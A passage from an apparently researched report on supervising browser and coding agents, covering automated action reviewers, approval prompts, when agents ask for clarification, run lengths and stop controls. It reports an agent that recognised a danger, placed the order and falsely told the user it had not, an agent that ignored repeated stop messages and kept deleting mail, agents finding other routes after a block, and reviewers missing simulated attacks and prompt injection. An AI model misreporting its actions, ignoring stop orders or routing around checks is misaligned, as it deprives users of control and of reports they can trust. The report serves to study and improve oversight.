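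The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't directly influence it. In the invoice task, the critic should veto a click on "Pay now" because the user asked only for downloads. But the veto depends on an accurate description. If the agent tried to click "Download" but aimed at the wrong part of the screen, the description would have to name the button that was actually there.

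Clicks are harder to review than typed commands because their effects depend on the page, whereas a command to delete a folder usually makes its effect clear. A reviewer may need to read the page to know what a button does, but reading it may expose the reviewer to a prompt injection. Chrome's design favours protection from injection, though Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

Chrome's critic can stop some bad actions, but it doesn't replace approval prompts. The agent is still supposed to ask the user before making a purchase or sending a message, or have the user complete that step. Chrome also checks sites against a fixed list and asks before the agent opens certain sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical information.

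### The change of defaults in 2026

Anthropic went further and made automated review the default within months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March and became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Users can still choose another mode, and a project's settings can't turn auto mode on for them.

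On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic said it had used the results from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published safety data was specifically for Claude Code.

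This leaves a gap in the evidence for browser agents. The published tests mostly involve commands and files, where a reviewer can often read exactly what will happen. Anthropic says it tested the safety check in Claude in Chrome extensively and had outside experts try to get dangerous actions past it, but its permissions guide gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. For tasks with real consequences, the guide suggests that users supervise closely and consider returning to manual approval. Few users are likely to change modes for each task, so the default mode will often determine how closely they supervise the agent.

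### What an automated reviewer can and can't replace

The strongest argument for automated review is that the reviewer doesn't get tired, which fits its steady catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Fewer interruptions also let the agent work for longer.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model still can't replace people as judges of what a user wants. A request is often too vague to show whether the user authorised an action. Sometimes only the user knows the missing information, such as how much risk they will accept, and a better model can't supply it. An attacker may also be able to deceive both the agent and the reviewer.

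The evidence from auto mode supports the first argument, since its misses often involve wrongly concluding that the user consented. Its design partly addresses the concern about attacks by keeping hostile text away from the reviewer. But improving the model or the design cannot recover information that the user never gave. Wang and colleagues also cited companies' continued reliance on human approval, but that argument is weaker now that Anthropic has changed its defaults.

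Automated reviewers can also make *systematic errors*, failing repeatedly on the same kind of case. A flaw in a widely used reviewer affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a careless user puts their own work at risk. An attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it many times, but a developer can also fix it for everyone at once. Anthropic fixed some flaws in auto mode's reviewer by working with Apollo Research, an AI safety startup that tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

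Users also lose some control over the outcome. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the request goes through Auto-review again and may still be denied. These restrictions protect users from approving something dangerous by habit, but they're frustrating when the reviewer is wrong.

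Some decisions may not reach the user. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Claude usually finds another method after a block, so it may produce the result in a way the user didn't expect. For example, an agent blocked from uploading an invoice summary to the accounts department's portal might email it instead.

An automated reviewer that looks for dangerous actions may not catch an unwanted choice. An approval prompt lets a user reject a hotel because it's too far from the station, even though booking it would be safe. Browser agents make many such choices, so automated review can't replace every check-in.

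The cost rule from earlier sections shows when it's still worth asking the user after an automated review. If the reviewer misses a share m of errors, and the user catches a share s of those, a prompt is worthwhile when

s × m × p × L > c

With the earlier figures of a 2% error rate, a 50-cent prompt and an 80% catch rate, the threshold without a reviewer was about $31. A reviewer that misses 17% raises it to about $184, but one that misses 81%, as auto mode did on AmPermBench, raises it to only about $39. Automated review can therefore replace many prompts when the request is clear, but far fewer when it is ambiguous.

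The threshold also depends on how many of the reviewer's missed errors the user catches. If the reviewer misses 17% of errors and the user catches only 5% of those, roughly the share that Anthropic's testers caught, asking the user for approval after the review is worthwhile only for errors that cost more than about $2,900. For smaller losses, the designer would do better to improve the approval prompt or make the action reversible than to add a second approval by the user.

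## How an agent decides for itself to stop and ask

An agent sometimes needs to stop before it proposes an action, because it lacks something only the user can supply. Confirmation rules and automated reviewers apply to actions the agent has already proposed, so the agent has to recognise these cases itself as it works.

### Four reasons to stop

| Reason | Browser example | What the agent should do |
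|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | The user wants a flight to San José, which could mean California or Costa Rica | Ask which one before searching |
| The choice depends on taste | Three sparkling waters share the lowest price but have different flavours | Show the options and how they differ |
| The screen isn't what the agent expected | A vendor's billing page opens under another company's name | Look again, and ask if the page is still wrong |
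| The next step looks harmful | The user orders a walnut cake for a colleague whose profile lists a nut allergy | Explain the conflict and wait |

The user already knows which San José they meant, so the agent can ask at the start. With the sparkling water, the user may have no preference until they see the flavours, so the agent has to search before asking.

Some agents have separate actions for different kinds of stop. The phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) can "clarify", which means asking for everything missing from the request in one question and then continuing. It can also hand control back to the user at a critical screen, such as a payment, with the information they need to decide. *VeriOS* (2025) describes an agent that labels each situation as normal or untrustworthy and must ask the user about the untrustworthy ones. Once the user answers, the agent must act,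 which prevents repeated questions but also rules out a follow-up when the answer is unclear.

### Choices that belong to the user

Blind and low-vision users particularly need these pauses because they can't glance at the page to see the other options. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four of these users a browser agent for a week and collected 576 requests that the websites could fulfil. The agent reported finishing 484 of them but had completed only 189 correctly. It made a mistake in 113 cases, and in the other 182 it made a choice the request had left open, without asking the user. The researchers discussed a small sample of tasks with the participants, who hadn't realised in 95% of the ambiguous cases that there were several valid options.

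The researchers then built Morae, a browser agent that pauses at such points. At each step i, its model reads the user's command, the page and the history of actions. It then writes questions for itself, such as whether several products meet the request, and answers them. An indicator A(i) is 1 if any answer reveals an ambiguity that matters. Another, I(i), is 1 if the agent has gathered enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. Morae chooses its next move as follows:

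- If it still has *critical actions* to take, it takes them first.
- If A(i) = 1 and I(i) = 1, it pauses and asks the user.
- If A(i) = 1 and I(i) = 0, it gathers more detail.
- If A(i) = 0, it continues with the task.

Critical actions are those that reveal the options the user has to choose between. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent has to search and sort by price before it can find out that products are tied for cheapest. It then shows the tied products in a short form that the user can fill in with a screen reader.

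Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause at a particular step. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator, among others.

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Paused at the right step when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Finished without pausing when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Precision (share of pauses that were correct) | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Recall (share of needed pauses made, leaving out early ones) | 69.8% | 59.1% |

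Morae caught more of the choices that the user needed to make, but it also interrupted more often. The published figures imply that it paused in roughly 38% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with about 22% for Operator. A simpler version checked for ambiguity at every step but didn't put critical actions first. Its precision was only 32.6%, and it often asked the user before it had identified the options.

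Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0 compared with 3.0). All ten preferred Morae, although it was slower, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator. The pauses may not explain the whole improvement, because Operator streamed its browser as images that a screen reader couldn't read, while Morae gave audio feedback. Some participants wanted to set how often the agent paused.

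In *Are We There Yet?*, a later study of desktop software, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent for three weeks. The agent fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. Participants wanted it to explain what it planned to do, ask for missing information and confirm its assumptions, especially before changes that were hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Participants also wanted to be able to approve, modify or stop an action.

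Participants wanted more from a check-in than a request for permission. Sometimes, when they were stuck, they wanted the agent to tell them where they were, what their options were and what to do next, and then leave the work to them. An agent that only asks yes-or-no questions when it pauses can't give this kind of help.

### Harm that no single page reveals

Suppose a colleague emails to ask for a spa session for Mei Lin. The booking page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and Mei's client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning about the booking, so the agent has to connect the two facts.

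*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless version. In Mei's case, the harmless version offers a pool at 32 °C. The agent reads an email, opens another site, fills in a form and confirms, which takes at least 10 to 12 steps. Server logs record what it confirmed. Stopping, asking the user and choosing a safe alternative all count as correct. In another version of each task, the user states the danger in one sentence of the instruction.

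| Model and reasoning setting | Harm done when the facts are only on screen | Harm done when the user states the danger | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
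| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The agents that did harm had nearly always seen the evidence. Across the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models, they opened the page containing the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs. They could usually recognise the danger too. When the researchers presented the same pages together and asked whether to proceed, models with reasoning switched on answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones.

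Some agents wrote down the conflict and then went ahead anyway. In one task, a version of DeepSeek wrote that it shouldn't order a paraffin-based ointment for a man who smoked in bed, because of the danger. Three steps later it ordered the ointment, then told the user it had not confirmed the order. A user who relied on that report would have had no reason to cancel.

The location of the warning also made a large difference. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did harm in 58.3% of runs when the colleague's email stated the danger outright, 14.4% when the user's instruction only quoted the colleague, and 7.6% when the user's instruction stated the danger itself. Users who know about a restriction should therefore include it in the request, even if the agent will read about it later.

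That works less well for money. The researchers replaced some of the safety limits with budgets and similar limits. Even when the user stated the limit, the same model broke it in 38.5% of runs with reasoning on, and in most of those runs it mentioned the limit and booked anyway. Software outside the model could enforce a spending cap more reliably.

Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the harm by stopping and explaining the conflict, but it also stopped on 20.9% of the harmless twins. It would probably stop less often on ordinary bookings, because the harmless twins in SEAM still contain facts, such as Mei's pregnancy, that would make a careful assistant check. GPT-6.1 Sol at its high setting had a harm rate of 0.2%, but this was because it often looped until it ran out of steps, and it completed only 24.2% of the harmless tasks.

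### One question before the final click

If a model can recognise the danger when asked, a designer might make the software ask just before the agent commits. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues tested this by replaying DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's runs up to the review page, where the next click would confirm the booking. One copy of the agent continued from that state, while another started from the same state but had to answer whether to submit or stop before continuing.

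| | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful bookings confirmed, reasoning off | 91.8% | 86.4% |
| Harmful bookings confirmed, reasoning on | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Harmless bookings completed, reasoning off | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Harmless bookings completed, reasoning on | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The question takes none of the user's time, but it sometimes makes the agent abandon a harmless booking. If one booking in a hundred had a hidden conflict, the question would be worthwhile with reasoning turned on when the harm was more than about 23 times as bad as an unfinished booking. Giving someone a dangerous medicine is easily that harmful.

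The effect varied greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. When the decisive fact was in the site's record, and so visible on the review page, the question cut harmful confirmations from 88% to 71% with reasoning off and from 64% to 37% with reasoning on. When the agent had read the fact in an email several steps earlier, the question had almost no effect. The agent's earlier text was still in its history, but the fact no longer seemed to affect its decision.

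A final question should therefore probably restate the relevant facts. The agent could write down each restriction when it reads it, and the software could show those notes again just before the agent commits to an action. The researchers didn't test this, but a smaller pilot offers some support. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's rate of harmful actions was 25% when a sentence stating the danger appeared in a screenshot and 7% when it appeared as text in the conversation. However, the researchers had already worked out the conflict for the agent, which is the harder part.

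The replay covers one model, and only runs in which that model had reached the review page without stopping. A general instruction at the start to check earlier screens for anything unsafe helped the same model more. It cut harmful actions by about 22 points, but also reduced harmless completions by 5.4 points with reasoning off and 2.7 with reasoning on.

### When the page changes before the click

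Even if the agent decides correctly, the page may change before it clicks, as happened with XLANG Lab's moving pop-up. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.5 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld. An approval prompt lengthens that gap. If the user takes a minute to answer, a sale may end or a pop-up may cover the button.

Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen while the main agent works. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target is still visible, and simple thresholds turn the answers into three interventions:

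- During reasoning, it *interrupts* the agent if a new event has made its view of the screen out of date.
- Just before a click, it *voids* the action if the target has moved or disappeared.
- After an action, it *wakes* the agent when the page has settled, so that the agent doesn't read a half-loaded screen.

In one colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent chose again.

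NightWatch reduced *stale* actions, those that a screen change had made invalid, from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps on 100 OSWorld tasks. On websites that change constantly, it raised task success from 39.5% to 44.2%. Without the check before each click, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch can't help much when a page changes faster than the agent can reason, because the new decision is also out of date by the time the agent makes it.

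Checking pixels alone is a crude alternative. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a fresh screenshot just before each click and comparing it with the earlier one in several ways. When Su and colleagues reproduced this method on the changing websites, success fell to 33.3%, mostly because the method could not distinguish harmless refreshes from changes that mattered. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) checks the button's identity where possible. If the button has gone, the software rejects the action instead of substituting a button with a similar name.

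These checks can miss a change in the information behind a decision. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a page can keep the same button in the same place while a value beside it changes. If a ticket's price rises from $90 to $140 after the user approves the purchase, "Buy" is still the right button. The software therefore needs to record the price, recipient or other details the user approved, compare them with the page just before the click, and ask the user again if they differ. None of these studies tested such checks with people answering approval prompts.

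The agent also needs to find out whether the click worked. A cookie banner can intercept a click, leaving the agent to type into a page that hasn't changed. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) argues that a check before the next action will catch this, but one step late. No action follows the last one in a task, so an agent that finishes by sending an email should check separately that the email was sent.

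### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

One of Morae's users wanted the agent to say how confident it was, so they would know when to step in. An agent could use the same estimate to decide when to ask, but the estimate is usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success.

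*Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents' confidence during long tasks. Halfway through, agents estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. An agent that used its own estimate in the cost rule would assume a 23% risk of failure when the real risk was 69%, so it would undervalue asking by a factor of three.

*Expected calibration error*, a standard measure of this problem, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success across the groups. Here it was 46.3 points, the same as the gap between the agents' average confidence and their average success rate. The two figures can match only if the agents were overconfident in practically every group, whether their stated confidence was high or low.

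Inflated scores can still be useful for ranking. If failed runs tend to have lower confidence than successful ones, a designer can ignore the percentages and have the agent ask in, say, the least confident tenth of cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this use, but warns against reading the scores as probabilities unless they have been recalibrated against real outcomes. *Last Step Matters* found that confidence predicted failure consistently less well halfway through a task than at the end. This is a problem because Gulati and colleagues found that answers help most when they arrive early.

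*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so, probably because code gives a definite result. Browser agents spend much of their time reading pages, so they may be especially prone to overconfidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests studying whether an agent's measured success rate on similar tasks would serve users better than its stated confidence.

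### Training an agent to ask

Developers can show a model examples of when to ask and when to continue. The BlueLM-GUI developers did this but found that the examples covered only a fraction of the obstacles on a real phone. They then let the model practise and rewarded it according to the state it left the phone in.

Rewarding only the final state could teach an agent to guess, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct choice made after asking. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives agents first-person images along with a browser, reviewed runs in which the user's request for an item was unclear. Among the 64 successful runs of three models, the agent picked the right item in 55 while at least two items were still plausible. In only three runs had the agent received a clarifying answer first.

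Another approach rewards the model for accurately predicting its own results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that this made the agents' early confidence more useful in two text-based environments without reducing their success. The test on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there. The agents mainly learned which tasks they tended to fail. A browser agent trained this way might learn that visa forms are difficult but not notice when it makes a mistake on one.

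### Measuring missed and needless questions

*CLEAT* (2026) counts needless questions as well as missed ones. Its trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they decided correctly.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines both kinds of error in a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. The score is

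Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the invoice request leaves out the month and the recipient's address. An agent asks five questions, one of which settles the month. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is about 29%. Ask-F1 weights every obstacle equally, so an agent that asks about the month but guesses the address gets the same score as one that asks about the address but guesses the month, though a wrong address could do far more harm.

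Recent benchmarks suggest that agents ask too little and about the wrong things. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on tasks where some missing details are in the user's history and others are known only to the user. The best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details it couldn't have found itself. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

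Simulated users make these results harder to interpret. In PersonaCUABench, 9% of the simulated answers contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. An agent could therefore ask a sensible question and do worse because of the answer. The benchmarks also can't measure how often agents ask in everyday use.

A user's wording can affect how often the agent asks. On tasks that involved an action, agents in PersonaCUABench asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked when a request left out constraints. It recommends that users state in advance which data the agent may use, what it may do and which changes need approval. For the invoice task, a user could tell the agent to download from three named sites, pay nothing and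 show the email before sending it.

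## How long an agent works before anyone checks

An agent that doesn't recognise when it should ask keeps working until it finishes or reaches a limit, or until someone stops it. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so designers have to decide how long an unsupervised run may last and how someone can end it.

### Three measures of length

People measure a run by the clock, by the number of actions the agent takes, or by the time a person would need to do the same work. These can differ greatly, as three invented runs show:

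| Run | Clock time | Actions | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 100 records from a website into a form | 25 minutes | 300 | 100 minutes |
| Wait for a vendor's email, then save the attachment | 2 hours | 4 | 1 minute |
| Select all the mail in a folder and delete it | 10 seconds | 2 | 10 seconds |

Clock time determines how long the user has to notice a problem. The number of actions matters more for reliability, because small errors add up. The time a person would need gives a rough idea of how difficult the work is. None of these measures captures potential harm. The deletion is the shortest run by all three, but it could do the most damage.

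### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figure based on human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length.

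METR explicitly says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon therefore does not set a safe limit on clock time or the number of actions.

An agent's time horizon isn't a safe limit on task length, because the agent fails half the time at that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who delegates a two-hour task won't usually know which group it belongs to.

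METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how short such tasks would have to be. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and P is the chance of success, then

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. With a slope of 0.6, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 58 minutes and 98% of the time on tasks of about three minutes.

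The three-minute figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be used as a limit. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Even the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The evidence for browsers is weaker still. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. METR had only overall scores for the original OSWorld, so it assumed the same slope as for software. Agents have since improved so much on that benchmark that the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

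A time horizon also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, and METR leaves out benchmarks where that relationship is too weak. On OSWorld 2.0, agents struggled with many short tasks, so a single time horizon for browser work could mislead users even if it were newly measured.

### How long people let Claude Code run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how long agents run in ordinary use. It drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface that other companies use to build Claude into their software. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each *turn* lasted, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

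The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

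Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes sooner with the same freedom, and more ambitious work takes longer. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, and infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Results from its own employees also support this inference. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

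Anthropic also contrasts the 42-minute turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although it acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap may be much smaller than it looks, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. An agent that worked seven times as fast would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes. METR's figure also comes from tests with no real-world consequences, and few users would leave an agent alone with important work if it had only a 50% chance of success.

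A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured runs in actions across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. Users who seemed to know the subject well typically got 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices.

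These figures would make poor limits for a browser agent, which can need dozens of clicks to fill in one form. A cap of 100 actions would rarely affect a coding turn, but it would stop a 318-action browser task less than a third of the way through.

### From approving each step to watching

In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

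Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can reject a bad action at the prompt, while people who have turned the prompts off have to watch the work and step in.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. The approval and interruption figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged at least roughly five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

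The reasons for stopping help to show what the interruptions mean. Claude classified samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
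| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An interruption rate of 9% therefore doesn't mean that users caught a mistake in 9% of turns. Some had simply got what they needed.

Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it has some sense of when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

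In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 318 actions would include two or three irreversible ones. The rate for browser agents may be different, since nearly half of the sampled actions were for software engineering.

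Switching from approving actions to watching them may suit browser agents less well than coding agents. Programmers can test code and compare versions before release, so a user who interrupts late can usually discard the bad changes. But if a browser agent has just sent an email, interrupting it is too late to stop the message. The study also measured users' behavior, not the resulting harm, so it can't show that watching is as safe as approving.

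Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this. It says rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. That standard is demanding, because the user has to notice the problem in time and the agent has to stop when told.

### The claim of runs nine times longer

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The article doesn't give the baseline length or the method, so multiplying the 45-second median by nine would be a mistake.

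Some of the increase comes from removing prompts. Suppose a session used to stop nine times, eight of them for approval prompts. Without those prompts, the average run is nine times longer, even if the agent does exactly the same work. The increase means that users are interrupted less, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can be trusted with longer tasks.

The companies in the article use auto mode for longer work. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. The work suited a long run because the agent could measure whether each experiment had improved the result, and people could review the changes in the morning before using them.

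Several of these users supervise Claude more closely when mistakes would be harder to contain. The same engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on live systems. Browser agents do much of their work in these riskier areas, so the Nuro run is a poor precedent for letting one handle a mailbox unsupervised overnight.

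### Limits on time, actions and spending

A limit can end a run even when nobody is there. *CLI reference*, a guide to Claude Code's commands, lists a cap on the number of rounds the agent may take and another on spending. Both apply only to runs without a user present. The spending cap covers the cost of using the model, so it wouldn't stop a browser agent from buying a $2,000 laptop with the user's card. A shopping agent needs a separate limit on purchases.

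Time limits are crude because agents can do so much in a few minutes. An agent that acts every six seconds takes 300 actions in half an hour, any of which could be a wrong payment. A limit can also stop the agent at a bad moment, such as after it cancels an old booking but before it makes the new one. Before the agent starts a group of linked actions, the software should check that enough time and money remain to finish them.

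### When a stop message doesn't stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, identified by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) as Meta's AI alignment director, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, which Willison reproduced, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting mail.

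At 6:00 p.m., Yue used her phone to ask the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

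OpenClaw was using typed commands, but the same thing could happen in a browser. The instruction to wait and the order to stop both depended on the model reading and following a message. A proper stop button has to work outside the model, by blocking the agent's next click or command, and the user has to be able to reach it from anywhere. This matters more as companies encourage people to leave agents unattended. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent that collects invoices from vendors' sites in a session the user can later continue on another device.

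Even a perfect stop button can't cancel an action that has already finished. If the user takes 20 seconds to notice a problem, the stop signal takes another four seconds to arrive, and the agent acts every six seconds, about four more actions will go through. If the first of them empties a folder, preventing the other three wouldn't help much. The software needs to delay actions like this briefly or ask for approval first.

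### Monitoring the run and reviewing it afterwards

Progress reports can help a user decide when to step in, but they shouldn't rely only on the agent's account. In several of the studies described earlier, the agent's log or final message was wrong. A report that shows the current cart, the number of records saved or the last confirmation page gives the user something to check.

Software can also monitor the whole sequence of actions to catch permitted steps that together produce a forbidden result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for signs that an agent is getting around one of the user's restrictions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training could improve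 their recall. Restrictions also need to be stored outside the conversation, as the case of Yue's inbox shows.

Reviewing the work afterwards interrupts the user least, but the user has to find the errors and be able to reverse them. Claude Code can rewind a session to an earlier point, but Anthropic warns that this restores only files Claude edited directly, not those it changed through shell commands. A browser agent can usually undo even less of its work.

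Each control has different weaknesses:

| Control | The user is away | Several agents are running | The action finishes before the stop arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, actions or spending | Still works | Works, but separate limits can add up to a large total | Prevents the action only if checked beforehand |
| Pause, stop or takeover | Fails unless the user can see the problem and reach the agent | The user may be watching the wrong one | Fails |
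| Progress reports | Go unread | Compete for attention | Arrive too late |
| Monitoring of the whole sequence | Can pause the run until the user returns | Works, but may miss harm spread across agents | Fails if the monitor reads only finished actions |
| Review and undo | Wait until the user returns | Build up into a long queue | Help only if someone can reverse the action |
| Approval before the action | The action waits | Prompts build up | Works, if the user catches the error |

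Running several agents at once weakens supervision even when the user is present. Suppose someone has four agents and checks them in rotation, one every five minutes. They see each agent once every 20 minutes, so an error that starts at a random time goes unseen for an average of 10 minutes. An agent that acts every six seconds takes 100 actions in that time.

Users can also be away for much longer than an evening. According to thezvi's commentary *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, Claude Code can repeat a task for up to seven days. The commentary also warns that a user who directs a desktop agent from a phone isn't watching the desktop closely.

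### A two-hour task on two schedules

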